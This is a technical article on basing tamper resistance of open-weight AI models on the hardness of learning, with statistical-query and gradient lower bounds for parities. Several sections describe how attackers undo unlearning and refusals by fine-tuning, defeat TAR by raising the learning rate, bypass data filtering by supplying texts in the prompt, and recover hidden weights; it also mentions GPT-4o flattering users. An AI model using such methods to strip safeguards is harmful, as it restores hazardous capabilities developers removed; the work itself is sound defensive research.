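# Computational Hardness of Learning as a Basis for Tamper-Resistant Neural Networks

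## The proposal and what a proof would have to show

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Concordia AI and Z.AI, 2026), a guide by a Chinese safety organisation and a Chinese model developer, uses this definition and adds that most models described as "open source" are only open-weight, because the release leaves out the training data and code. The weights are enough to run the model on private hardware, study it and train it further, and nobody can recall them after release. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its closed model GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. As *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out, OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b,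 an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month.

Developers would rather not give users some capabilities, such as detailed help with dangerous pathogens. Training the model to refuse does little to prevent this, because the knowledge is still in the parameters and a short round of further training (fine-tuning) removes the refusals. So developers try to remove the capability itself. Unlearning trains a finished model to do badly on the unwanted topic while keeping its other skills. One common method, RMU, pushes the network's internal activations on hazardous text towards a random direction and keeps its activations on other text close to what they were. With data filtering, the developer deletes the relevant documents before training, so that the model never learns the topic. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) takes this approach.

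A relearning attack is further training of the released model to bring the capability back. Tamper resistance is measured by how many training steps, or how much data or computation, the attack needs. So far it has been low: Casper and colleagues report that attackers have consistently undone unlearning within dozens of training steps. All of this evidence comes from trying attacks, and a defence that survives every attack tried may still fail against a new one. Theoretical computer science offers firmer evidence, in the form of proofs that certain functions take an astronomical amount of computation to learn, however many examples the learner has. The proposal is to make relearning a removed capability hard in that sense. Ideally the defender could also increase the difficulty, as a cryptographer does by choosing a longer key.

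### Learning as a mathematical problem

Learning theory models the capability as an unknown function f that gives each input x, a string of n bits, a label of 0 or 1. For a language model, x could be a question with a proposed answer, where the label indicates whether the answer is right. The function f belongs to a publicly known set of functions, the concept class C, but which member of C it is remains secret. The learner receives labelled examples (x, f(x)), with each x drawn at random from an input distribution D, such as n fair coin flips, and outputs a hypothesis h. The error of h is the probability that h(x) differs from f(x) on a fresh input drawn from D.

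Leslie Valiant's 1984 definition of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is the usual standard. An algorithm PAC-learns C if, for every f in C, every distribution D and all small positive numbers ε and δ, it outputs a hypothesis with error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. It is efficient if its running time is polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ. The hypothesis can be any program that predicts the labels, even one that does not resemble f. This suits the problem because an attacker does not care how the network implements the restored capability. Many hardness theorems fix D in advance, usually to uniformly random bits, which makes them stronger because the learner fails even when it knows the distribution.

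Weak learning asks for much less: accuracy of 1/2 + γ, where γ may shrink as n grows but no faster than one over a polynomial. For a fixed D, a theorem that rules out weak learning is much stronger than one that rules out 99% accuracy. (If the algorithm has to cope with every distribution, the difference disappears. Robert Schapire proved in 1990 that one can then combine weak learners into an accurate one.)

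A learner can fail because it has too little data, and even with enough data it can fail because it has too little computing time. Suppose the class C contains 2^100 functions. By a standard counting argument, (ln|C| + ln(1/δ))/ε labelled examples are enough to ensure that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in C that fits them all has error at most ε. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, that is only about 740 examples. But finding a function that fits them by trying the members of C one by one could mean testing about 10^30 candidates, and for some classes nobody knows a much faster method.

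The proposal relies on a computational barrier to learning, which remains even when the attacker has the whole dataset. A shortage of data protects a released model only until somebody compiles a dataset and shares it. Well-studied candidates for the computational barrier include noisy parities and functions built from cryptography. A parity indicates whether a hidden set of input bits contains an odd number of ones. When every label is correct, linear algebra finds the hidden set quickly, but nobody knows an efficient method once a random fraction of the labels is wrong.

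Under these definitions, only a class of functions can be hard to learn, because for any single function f there is a trivial algorithm that ignores the data and outputs f. Anyone who claims that a hazardous capability is hard to learn therefore has to specify which class it comes from and explain why an attacker could not rule out most of that class beforehand.

### The game between defender and attacker

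The defender starts with a model θ₀ that has the unwanted capability (or with training data that would produce one), applies some removal procedure and publishes weights θ. The attacker receives θ, data on the removed capability and a budget B. He may run any attack a from a family A(B) that the budget allows, and he ends up with new weights a(θ). Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, write the defender's goal as a pair of conditions. In slightly simplified notation:

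U(θ₀) − U(θ) ≤ κ, and M(a(θ)) ≤ s for every attack a in A(B).

Here U measures the abilities the defender wants to keep, κ is the collateral damage the defender will accept, M is the score on the removed capability, and s is the score at which the attack counts as a success. Without the first condition, the defender could win by publishing random numbers. The full version also takes the worst case over ways of asking the question and scores the model at the numerical precision people use to run it.

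Proud and Fram tested existing methods against this goal, and none met it. A theorem would have to cover more than the attacks tested. It would have to show that every attack in A(B) fails, which amounts to a lower bound on the budget a successful attack needs. That bound cannot exceed the budget for training a model from scratch, because an attacker with that much computing power can ignore θ. So, as Proud and Fram note, no change to the weights makes recovery impossible.

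The hardness has to be selective, because people download open weights partly to adapt them. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) therefore requires that harmless fine-tuning still work, and tests this on economics texts. This requirement rules out some otherwise attractive solutions. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built a defence that slows down training on every kind of data, which they list as a limitation.

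### Recovery time and certificates

A lower bound needs a unit of cost. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, a paper from October, count training updates. An attack protocol P, in their definition, specifies which parameters to train, the optimizer, the step sizes and any random sampling of the data. Let L be the average loss on the attacker's dataset, θₜ the weights after t updates, and λ the loss at which the attack has succeeded. The recovery time is the first moment at which the expected loss gets down to λ:

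T(θ, P) = min { t : E[L(θₜ)] ≤ λ }.

The expectation runs over the attack's own randomness, and T is infinite if the loss never falls that far.

A certificate is a lower bound on the attack time T(θ, P) that depends only on something measurable in the released model. If g(θ) is the measured quantity, the certificate is a function b with b(g(θ)) ≤ T(θ, P) for every release in a stated class. It is attack-relative if it holds for one protocol P, and robust if it holds for every protocol in a larger family, including the fastest. By assumption, the model starts above the loss threshold, so any successful attack takes at least one update, and a certificate is informative only when its bound exceeds one update.

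The two kinds of certificate can differ greatly. In the February paper on convergence rates, Rosati and colleagues attacked a model protected by TAR, the method from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, and tested it on WMDP-bio, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for hazardous biological knowledge. The score barely changed in 510 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but passed 60% after about 66 steps at 10⁻⁵. An attack-relative certificate for the slower rate could have been correct, and an attacker would still have got round it by raising the learning rate.

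Step counts also have a gap, because they omit any work the attacker does before training. In the October paper, Rosati and colleagues count only the updates that come afterwards, so someone who spends a month transforming the weights and then needs a single update has a recovery time of one. To turn a bound on steps into a bound on total computation, one has to add the computation used to transform the weights.

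### Four things that a theorem has to fix

Anyone proving such a bound must first specify which attacks it covers, what data the attacker has, how much the published weights help, and how well an attack must work to count as a success. Different choices give similar-looking theorems that protect against very different attackers.

A theorem that covers fewer kinds of attack is easier to prove, but it leaves attackers more ways around it. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) assumes that the provider hardens a small, safety-critical part of the network, for example by freezing or encrypting it, and leaves the rest trainable. The attacker may use any data and any optimizer on the exposed weights. The threat model excludes attacks that delete, bypass, replace or independently retrain the protected part, on the ground that these take far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. That may well be true, but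 the paper assumes it, and a proof ought to establish claims of this sort. The February paper by Rosati and colleagues excludes attackers with the resources to train from scratch or to distil the model by training a new one on its outputs.

Some routes involve no training. Casper and colleagues describe a model that had no knowledge of biological threats because its training data had been filtered, but could still answer questions about them when researchers put a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer in its prompt. A lower bound on training steps, however large, does not prevent this.

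The attacker's data matters as much. Theorists usually assume that the learner receives independent random examples from D, but a real attacker can choose what to train on. Textbooks present material in teaching order, worked solutions show the intermediate steps, and another model can label any question the attacker invents. Some classes that are hard to learn from random examples become easy with this kind of help. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) considers a demanding setting for the defender, in which the attacker's future data is clean and disjoint, so a defence cannot rely on recognising particular examples. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether the need to obtain good data is much of a bottleneck.

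The level of success the theorem has to rule out depends on the capability. If a modest edge over chance is already dangerous, it has to rule out weak learning. If the capability is a procedure of twenty steps that must all be right, an attacker with 60% accuracy on each step (and independent errors) completes it about four times in 100,000, and a bound on high accuracy might be enough. The theorem also has to cover different ways of asking. Proud and Fram applied RMU to models from the Qwen3 family, and their deepest edits cut accuracy at ranking possible completions of a geographical fact to between 47% and 60%. When they instead asked the same models a yes-or-no question about each candidate, the true answer ranked first every time. Those edits also did more collateral damage than the experimenters allowed, so they would have failed the game anyway, but a theorem about only the first format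 would not have covered the surviving knowledge.

### Why hardness from a random start is not enough

Standard learning theory is least equipped to handle the requirement that a proof account for the help the published weights give an attacker. Its theorems usually concern a learner who knows only that f belongs to C. This roughly describes a network with random initial weights, but not an attacker who holds θ.

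Suppose, as an extreme case, that a defender has a network that computes f perfectly and multiplies its output by a new parameter set to zero. The published model's outputs then reveal nothing about f. Yet an attacker can restore f by changing that one parameter, even if f comes from the hardest known class of functions to learn.

Ordinary pretraining also helps, even when the model has not been trained on the target task. In an experiment by Rosati and colleagues with BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, a pretrained network that had not been adapted to the task needed about 75 steps to reach the target. A network with random initial weights had not reached it after 1,000 steps.

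For a filtered model one can say a little more. Suppose the defender's training run cost K and used nothing that depends on f. Anybody could then repeat it. A learner starting from nothing could pay K to produce θ, run the relearning attack at cost R, and so learn f for K + R in total. If a theorem shows that every algorithm needs at least H to learn f, it follows that

R ≥ H − K.

So hardness from scratch carries over to relearning in this case, but under conditions that are difficult to meet. H has to exceed the computation used in the whole pretraining run, or the inequality gives no useful bound. The theorem has to cover every algorithm, including those that first train on a lot of other material, and a bound for gradient descent from random weights does not. The training data also has to be independent of f. Text on general biology is hardly independent of hazardous biology, since both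 describe the same organisms. The argument does not apply to an unlearned model, because the defender made θ from weights that contained f.

### Published calls for cryptographic or complexity-based guarantees

As of December 2026, no known preprint turns the hardness of learning into a complete tamper-resistance scheme, though a proposal in a blog or forum post could have been missed. Several groups have called for work in this direction or studied a related problem.

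Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, come closest in form. They treat a release as a set of algorithms, including one that transforms the weights before publication, and define security through three cryptography-style games. Across the games, the attacker tries to recover the original weights, to run the released model with less computation than its designer intended, or to tell which of two sets of original weights a release came from. They want designers to state their hardness assumptions and prove that breaking the scheme would mean solving the underlying hard problem.

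Yang and colleagues' own case study is a good argument for this. TaylorMLP, a scheme that hides some of a model's weights behind the coefficients of a Taylor series, came with no such proof. They recovered more than 99.7% of the hidden parameters in every model they tried, for at most 22 cents of computing time. But none of the three games covers relearning, because an attacker who teaches the released model a removed capability has not recovered the old weights, saved any running costs or identified a source.

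Other papers use these mathematical tools for different purposes. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) draws on lower bounds for statistical queries (questions about averages over the data) and on pseudorandom functions, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. It studies how hard it is for a safety filter with limited computing power to recognise harmful behaviour. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) requires the person who fine-tunes a model to prove cryptographically to a regulator or platform that the changes obey a stated policy. This helps with people who want approval, but not with an attacker who works in private and never submits a proof.

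Most of the remaining calls concern encryption. After proving a limit on their own class of defences, Rosati and colleagues recommend, but do not build, secure hardware and functional encryption, in which a key lets its holder compute one chosen function of the encrypted data and nothing else. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests Deep-Lock, which encrypts parameters so that only authorised users can modify the model, and describes such approaches as early-stage. Concordia AI and Z.AI find cryptographic and hardware methods promising in concept but not yet demonstrated at the scale of frontier models. Casper and colleagues put the practical limit of homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, at tens of millions of parameters. They also decline to call a model encrypted this way an open-weight release, because users cannot run the full model on their own. Under the proposal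 here, by contrast, the weights would stay readable and only the relearning would be computationally hard.

In its research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory*, the UK AI Security Institute seeks formal guarantees and impossibility results, mainly for methods by which people or weaker systems supervise stronger ones. Two of its open problems are related to this subject. One is to find a natural class of functions that cannot be PAC-learned efficiently but can be defended efficiently against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. The other is to determine whether a backdoor could serve as a security measure, for example by keeping a model from considering certain harmful plans. The agenda has no item on how hard it is to relearn from published weights.

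## Lower bounds for learners that see only averages

If P equaled NP, every class of efficiently computable functions would be easy to learn, so a proof that no fast algorithm can learn some such class would also prove that P differs from NP. Theorists therefore prove lower bounds for restricted learners instead. One especially productive restriction lets the learner ask for averages over the data but not see individual examples. Gradient descent also works from averages, so these results are directly relevant to fine-tuning.

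### The statistical query model

In *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, Kearns (1998) introduced the restriction to averages to find algorithms that tolerate wrong labels. A single bad label can mislead a learner that revises its hypothesis after one example. Overall proportions are safer because a learner can correct them for a known error rate. Kearns therefore replaced the stream of random examples with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers one type of question.

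From here on, labels are +1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1, which simplifies the algebra. A statistical query (SQ) consists of a function q(x, y) with values between −1 and 1, and a tolerance τ. If f is the unknown function, the oracle returns some number v that satisfies

|v − E[q(x, f(x))]| ≤ τ,

where the average runs over inputs x from the distribution D. Any number in that range is a legal answer, including the least helpful one. A learner might ask, for instance, how much more often the label agrees with the seventh input bit than disagrees with it.

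Someone with real data can simulate the oracle by averaging q over a sample. The survey *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) gives the number of examples needed for each of k queries as a constant times log(k/δ)/τ², where δ is the allowed chance of failure. Ignoring the logarithm, a tolerance of 0.01 corresponds to about 10,000 examples. An efficient SQ learner makes polynomially many queries, and its tolerance never falls below one over a polynomial.

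Restricting a learner to averages rules out few known learning methods. Kearns found that almost every class with a known efficient PAC learner also had an efficient SQ learner, with parities as the notable exception. Reyzin lists gradient descent, support vector machines, principal component analysis and k-means clustering among the methods with an SQ version. The few methods without one are variants of Gaussian elimination, hashing and bucketing.

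### Why averages do not reveal a parity

For a set S of input positions, let χ_S(x) be −1 if x has an odd number of ones in S, and +1 otherwise. These functions are called parities, and there are 2^n of them on n bits. Suppose the inputs are uniformly random and the learner knows everything except S.

Any two different parities are uncorrelated. The product χ_S(x)χ_T(x) is a parity over the positions in exactly one of the two sets. Flipping the bit at any one of those positions changes the product's sign, so the inputs fall into pairs that cancel, and the product averages to zero. When S and T are the same set, the product is always 1.

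Now take any query q. Since the label y is +1 or −1, one can always write

q(x, y) = a(x) + y·h(x), with a(x) = [q(x, 1) + q(x, −1)]/2 and h(x) = [q(x, 1) − q(x, −1)]/2.

If the target is χ_S, the true answer is therefore E[a(x)] + c_S, where c_S = E[h(x)χ_S(x)]. The term E[a(x)] is the same for every parity, so only the correlation c_S depends on S.

Few of these correlations can be large. Subtract from h its component along every parity and average the square of what remains. The average of a square cannot be negative, and the cross terms vanish because distinct parities are uncorrelated, so

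0 ≤ E[(h − Σ c_S χ_S)²] = E[h²] − Σ c_S².

Since h lies between −1 and 1, the squares c_S² add up to at most 1. Each parity with |c_S| > τ contributes more than τ² to the sum, so there are fewer than 1/τ² of them.

Suppose the oracle answers every query with E[a(x)], the part that does not depend on S. For all but 1/τ² of the parities this is a legal answer. The learner may choose each query in the light of earlier answers, but this gains it nothing, because it could have computed all those answers itself. After k queries it has ruled out at most k/τ² parities. To get from 2^n candidates down to one it needs

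k ≥ (2^n − 1)τ², or about 2^n·τ² queries.

Learning to predict even slightly better than guessing requires a similar effort. A hypothesis with accuracy 1/2 + γ has correlation 2γ with the target, and by the same counting argument, no hypothesis can correlate that strongly with more than 1/(4γ²) parities. For an accuracy of 51%, that limit is 2,500 of the 2^n parities.

With n = 100 and τ = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 2^100 × 10⁻¹², or about 1.3 × 10^18 queries, and answering each one from data would take around 10^12 examples. Each additional input bit doubles the number of queries, so the defender can increase n to make learning harder, much as one would lengthen a cryptographic key.

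The bound for sparse parities is much weaker. There are about 8.25 × 10^12 ways to choose 5 positions out of 1,000, and the same argument applies with that number in place of 2^n. At τ = 10⁻³, the bound is about 8 million queries. One gradient of a network with ten million weights contains ten million averages, so the theorem does not rule out such a network succeeding after a single training step.

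These lower bounds require a non-zero tolerance. Blum, Furst and colleagues (1994), in *Weakly Learning DNF and Characterizing Statistical Query Learning Using Fourier Analysis*, point out that with zero tolerance and uniform inputs, a learner can find the label of any input by asking whether a particular labelled example has non-zero probability. It can learn a parity with n such questions, because the label of the input whose only 1 is at position i shows whether i belongs to S.

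### The statistical query dimension

Blum and colleagues introduced a general measure of how hard a concept class is to learn, based on how many nearly uncorrelated functions it contains. The SQ dimension of a concept class under a distribution D is the largest d for which the class contains d functions whose pairwise correlations are all at most 1/d³ in absolute value. They proved that if d is at least 16 and the tolerance is at least 1/d^(1/3), a learner needs at least d^(1/3)/2 queries to bring its error below 1/2 − 1/d³.

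Modern versions allow correlations of up to 1/d and give a cleaner bound, which Reyzin states as at least (dτ² − 1)/2 queries. Reyzin also gives a short proof by Balázs Szörényi of a slightly weaker result, for queries that ask only about correlations. Let A be the set of functions, among the d, that have correlation at least τ with the query function h. The sum of the functions in A has correlation at least |A|τ with h. Because the functions are nearly uncorrelated, the squared length of their sum is at most |A| + |A|²/d. By Cauchy–Schwarz, |A|²τ² cannot exceed this, so |A| ≤ d/(dτ² − 1). The same limit holds for functions with correlation −τ or below, so an answer of zero rules out at most 2d/(dτ² − 1) functions. For parities under uniform inputs, d is 2^n, and the general bound is about half of the one derived above.

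A small dimension also makes weak learning easy for an attacker. The attacker takes a largest possible set of d nearly uncorrelated functions from the class and queries the target's correlation with each one. At least one correlation must be noticeable, because otherwise the target could be added to the set, making it larger. That function is a weak hypothesis. In Blum and colleagues' version, this takes d queries of tolerance 1/(3d³). So a class resists SQ learners only if it contains a very large number of nearly uncorrelated functions. If all the candidates for a removed capability broadly agree, an attacker can do better than chance using a few averages.

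These bounds need no assumption about P and NP or about cryptography, because they depend on how much the answers reveal and hold even if the learner does unlimited computation between queries. Kearns stresses that the result separates the two models of learning "with no unproven complexity assumptions".

### Gradients as bundles of queries

Let p_w(x) be the output of a network with weights w. Training with the squared loss ½(p_w(x) − f(x))² follows the gradient, whose entry for weight j is

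E[p_w(x)·∂_j p_w(x)] − E[f(x)·∂_j p_w(x)],

where ∂_j is the derivative with respect to that weight. The target f appears only in the second average. After rescaling, each entry is therefore a statistical query about the correlation between f and one derivative of the network. Training a network with N weights for T steps takes TN queries. Momentum, Adam and other rules for turning gradients into weight changes need no further ones, since they only process answers that the learner already has. Feldman, Guzmán and Vempala, in *Statistical Query Algorithms for Mean Vector Estimation and Stochastic Convex Optimization*, likewise showed that popular gradient-type methods can run on statistical queries alone.

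This picture omits a source of error, which the lower bound needs because an exact gradient would be a query with zero tolerance. It also omits that in practice people compute gradients on small batches of examples rather than on the whole distribution. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) address both in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*. They clip each gradient entry to the range from −1 to 1, round it to a multiple of the precision ρ, and use a batch of b fresh examples at every step.

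An average over b examples differs from the true average by about 1/√b. If ρ is much larger than this, rounding hides the sampling error, and the learner might as well have asked an oracle about the whole distribution. Abbe and colleagues prove that when

bρ² > C·log(TN/δ),

for some fixed constant C, an SQ learner with TN queries of tolerance ρ/8 can do as well as the batch-trained network, up to an extra error of δ. The parity bound then applies, and TN has to reach roughly 2^n·ρ²/64. For n = 100, ρ = 10⁻³ and a billion weights, that is about 2 × 10^13 training steps.

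But with those numbers, and with δ = 0.01 and C set to 1 for illustration, the condition requires about 56 million examples per step. With a batch of 1,000, it would hold only if the gradient entries, which lie between −1 and 1, were rounded to multiples of about 0.24 or more. When bρ is below 1/8, there is no such barrier, and a network built for the purpose can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples. For a batch of 1,000, that means a precision finer than 1/8,000. Between the two thresholds, neither theorem applies.

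A batch of b examples gives a tolerance of only roughly 1/√b. The rule still helps estimate how many examples a learner needs: about 2^n·τ² queries, each using 1/τ² examples, require about 2^n examples in total, whatever the tolerance τ. In 2005, Ke Yang proved a rigorous version for a learner that receives actual sample averages instead of the oracle's least helpful answers. In Reyzin's statement of the result, such a learner needs a total number of examples at least proportional to the SQ dimension. However, Yang's model uses a fresh batch for every one-bit question. Abbe and colleagues point out that a gradient contains the answers to many questions about the same batch, and that a learner can combine these answers to reconstruct individual examples. Sampling error alone therefore does not protect against ordinary training with small batches.

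### How little the gradient depends on the target

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, reached a similar conclusion without an oracle. They fix the weights w, draw the target h at random from a family H of mutually uncorrelated functions, and measure how much the gradient varies with the choice of h. If F_h is the average loss when h is the target, the quantity of interest is

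Var(H, F, w) = E_h ‖∇F_h(w) − E_h′ ∇F_h′(w)‖².

This is how much the exact gradient changes when the labels come from another member of the family, so it measures the signal available to the learner, not the noise from sampling different batches.

Their theorem bounds it by G(w)²/|H|, where G(w)² is an upper bound on the average squared length of the derivative of the network's output with respect to its weights. For the squared loss, the gradient is, as above, a vector that does not depend on h minus the vector of correlations E[h(x)·∂_j p_w(x)]. For each weight j, the sum of the squares of these correlations over all h in H is at most E[(∂_j p_w(x))²], by the same argument that bounded the correlations of a query. Averaging over h divides this by |H|, and summing over the weights gives the bound. A similar proof covers classification losses such as the hinge loss.

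For parities, |H| is 2^n. If a network has a billion weights and G² is also a billion, then at n = 100 the gradients for different secret sets typically differ in length by less than 3 × 10⁻¹¹, taking all billion entries together. The theorem holds for any architecture, so a deeper or wider network can help only through its effect on G.

The authors also trained a network with one hidden layer, ten times as wide as the input, on random parities of increasing length. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as the inputs grew, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than guessing in a reasonable time. A network of this size can represent every parity on its inputs, so the failure must come from training.

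A small variance at each fixed w does not prove that a whole training run fails, because differences of 10⁻¹¹ could add up or move the weights somewhere informative. To rule this out, the formal version again assumes that the learner receives each gradient with a small arbitrary error, which can be far below machine precision. Under that assumption, the number of steps must grow exponentially.

### Cross-predictability

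An oracle that always gives the least helpful answer is a poor model of a computer. Rounding errors and random noise do not conspire against anyone. Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, replaced the hostile error with random noise, and asked about a target drawn at random instead of the worst one in the class. They measure the difficulty of a distribution over functions by its cross-predictability,

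CP = E_{F,F′} (E_x[F(x)F′(x)])²,

where F and F′ are two independent draws. It is the average squared correlation between two functions from the distribution, and shows how well one could predict the target by picking another function at random. If the distribution always yields the same function, CP is 1. For a uniformly random parity it is 2^−n, the chance of drawing the same parity twice. For a random k-sparse parity it is one over the number of ways to choose k positions from n.

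In a longer version, Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, bound the error of gradient descent with batches of m examples and random noise of size σ added to each gradient:

error ≥ 1/2 − (J/σ)·(1/m + CP)^(1/4).

The junk flow J is the sum over all steps of the step size times the length of the average gradient when the labels are coin flips. It appears in the bound because the proof compares a training run on the true labels with one on coin flips. If the true labels barely change the gradients, the noise hides the difference and the two runs end in nearly the same distribution of networks. A network trained on coin flips gets half of the true labels right, so a network trained on the true labels cannot then do much better. The bound holds for every architecture and all starting weights, provided both are fixed before the target is drawn.

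For parities on 100 bits and exact averages (m infinite), the last factor is 2^−25, so J/σ must be at least 3.4 million to reach 60% accuracy. But with batches of a million examples, 1/m is much larger than CP, and the bound no longer rules out 60% accuracy once J/σ exceeds about 3. So this theorem, too, mainly limits attackers who average over very large batches.

The attacker decides whether to add noise to the gradients, and the theorem requires only a tiny amount. If σ shrinks as slowly as 2^(−n/8), for example, the bound for exact averages still tends to 1/2 exponentially fast as n grows. Noise this small is also very different from wrong labels. In the 2018 paper, Abbe and Sandon note that if it were added to the labels instead of the gradients, the labels would stay readable and Gaussian elimination would still find the parity. But an attacker can shrink σ by computing with more digits.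 Each additional binary digit halves σ, so about 25 more would cancel the factor 2^−25. The attack might still fail at that precision, but this theorem would no longer show it.

Abbe and Sandon show that, under polynomial limits on network size, steps and noise, gradient descent can learn random k-sparse parities if and only if k stays constant as n grows. For constant k, a simple construction is a network whose first layer already computes all the k-sparse parities. At k = 5 and n = 1,000, that layer has about eight trillion units, so a network of polynomial size can still be very large.

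### From "some parity is hard" to "this parity is hard"

By the SQ bound, every algorithm fails on some parity, and by the average-case versions, it fails on most. An algorithm could still do well on one particular parity. This limits how far the bounds apply to open-weight models, because a defender can't choose the function that makes up a dangerous capability. Which changes make a virus more transmissible, for example, is fixed by biology. If the defender could choose the function, they would pick S at random, as a cryptographer picks a key, and the average-case theorem would suffice. If the capability is a fixed function, a theorem about a random member of its class applies only as far as that function is typical.

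A fixed function can be hard for particular algorithms but not for all of them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty in their own result comes from the random choice of the set, and that a suitable recurrent network can learn the parity of all the bits. Yet ordinary networks fail on that parity too. In a 2018 experiment, Abbe and Sandon trained a network with three hidden layers on 1,000 pictures of a 13 × 13 grid, in which each square was black with probability 1/2. The label was the parity of the number of black squares, so there was no secret set to find. The network fitted the training pictures but did no better than guessing on new ones, although it had several times as many pictures as linear algebra would have needed.

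Symmetry extends the average-case bound to some specific parities. If the starting weights are drawn independently from one distribution, shuffling the input positions does not change how training behaves on average. The parity of a given 50 out of 100 positions is then exactly as hard to learn as the parity of a random 50, and the average-case bound applies because there are about 10^29 such sets. The argument gives no useful bound for the parity of all 100 bits, because there is only one set of that size.

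*Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) closes the rest of the gap for one kind of network. The network has a single hidden layer of r ReLU neurons, each of which outputs the larger of zero and a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The loss is the negative of the correlation between the network's output and the parity, so a perfect network would score −1 and a worthless one 0. The algorithm is perturbed gradient descent, which starts from random Gaussian weights with standard deviation σ. At each step, it moves along the exact average gradient with step size η and adds fresh Gaussian noise, also with standard deviation σ.

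Suppose that there are at least 30 input bits and that the size of S satisfies

|S| ≥ 72·max{ln(6rnσ), ln(5rnσ²(T + 1))}.

Then, after T steps, the loss lies within e^(−|S|/18) of zero, with probability at least

1 − (η√T/(2σ) + T + 2)·e^(−|S|/18).

This holds for every set S of that size, including the set of all bits. The network is again large enough, since |S| + 1 neurons with moderate weights can compute the parity exactly.

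A ReLU neuron is active when a weighted sum of its inputs is positive, and the gradient for its weights depends on how strongly this on–off pattern correlates with the parity. With equal weights the correlation can be fairly large, on the order of 1/√|S|. The proof relies on a new result from Shoshani and Shamir, who show that with random Gaussian weights the average squared correlation is below 6e^(−|S|/4). The gradient is therefore tiny almost everywhere, and the added noise dominates it. The weights then move almost exactly like a random walk, which is very unlikely to reach one of the rare regions with a useful gradient or to end at a good network by chance.

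The constants are far from tight. With 10,000 neurons, 2,000 input bits, σ = 0.01 and a million steps, the condition requires a parity of at least 1,658 bits, but training stalled at around 30 bits in experiments by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. Above the threshold, the guarantee is extremely strong, with a loss within about 10⁻⁴⁰ of zero.

The restrictions on the algorithm are a bigger limitation than the constants. For the squared loss, which is used far more often, Shoshani and Shamir have a result only for a single neuron. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent is also outside the theorem, because the proof requires noise that is equally strong in all directions, and the noise from sampling examples is not. Shoshani and Shamir conjecture that parities are hard for a very broad class of architectures and gradient methods, but some restriction is unavoidable, since specially built networks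 do learn parities. The theorem also doesn't apply to a network with many layers that starts from pretrained weights, which is what someone attacking a language model would have.

### The tamper-resistance theorem for a removed parity

If the removed capability were a parity, these results would give a precise guarantee. Let S be a uniformly random subset of n input positions and let the capability be the function χ_S on uniformly random inputs. The developer publishes weights θ from a training run that used nothing depending on S, as with ideal data filtering. The attacker gets θ and unlimited computing power, but learns about S only through k statistical queries of tolerance τ, to which the oracle may give any legal answers. Then

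Pr[the attacker's final model has accuracy at least 1/2 + γ] ≤ (k/τ² + 1/(4γ²))/2^n,

where the probability covers the choice of S and any randomness in the attack. The proof is the counting argument from the parity bound. At most k/τ² sets are inconsistent with the uninformative answers. For all the others the attacker ends up with the same model, and that model can have the required accuracy on at most 1/(4γ²) of them.

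Someone who trains N weights for T steps, and receives every gradient entry (scaled to lie between −1 and 1) with tolerance τ, makes TN queries. To succeed with probability at least one half, the attacker therefore needs

T ≥ (τ²/N)·(2^(n−1) − 1/(4γ²)).

For n = 100, τ = 10⁻⁶, a billion weights and a target accuracy of 51%, this comes to about 630 million steps. At n = 128 it is about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ steps.

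By the standards of the game between defender and attacker, this is a remarkably good result. The certificate is robust because it covers every architecture, optimizer and learning rate, so raising the learning rate, which defeated TAR, would not help the attacker. It rules out even weak learning. The developer does not have to alter the weights, so the defense causes no collateral damage and does not obstruct harmless fine-tuning. Pretraining does not weaken the bound either, because only queries about S count and the developer's training run made none. In the inequality R ≥ H − K, by contrast, the attacker could subtract all the compute K used in that run. Like that inequality, the theorem does not cover unlearned models.

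The theorem is also unconditional within its model, so no future discovery about P and NP or about cryptography could overturn it. But it assumes that the attacker sees only averages, each with an error of up to τ. Real attackers have the examples themselves, and for n = 100, Gaussian elimination can find S almost instantly from a little over a hundred correctly labelled examples.

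## Ways in which parities become learnable

An attacker who wanted to recover a parity on 100 bits would treat each labelled example as a linear equation and solve the equations together, rather than start with gradient descent.

### Solving for the hidden set

For this purpose it is easier to go back to labels of 0 and 1, and to add modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0. Write the hidden set S as a string s with a 1 at every position that belongs to S. The label of an input x is then s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + sₙxₙ. Suppose there are four bits, S consists of positions 1 and 3, and the attacker has these examples:

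| Example | Input | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1100 | 1 |
| B | 0110 | 1 |
| C | 0111 | 1 |
| D | 1110 | 0 |

If he adds two inputs bit by bit and also adds their labels, he gets another correctly labelled example. B + C is 0001 with label 0, so position 4 is not in S. A + D is 0010 with label 1, so position 3 is in S. B + D is 1000 with label 1, so position 1 is in S. A + B + D is 0100 with label 0, so position 2 is not in S. The four examples are therefore enough to identify S as {1, 3} from 16 candidates.

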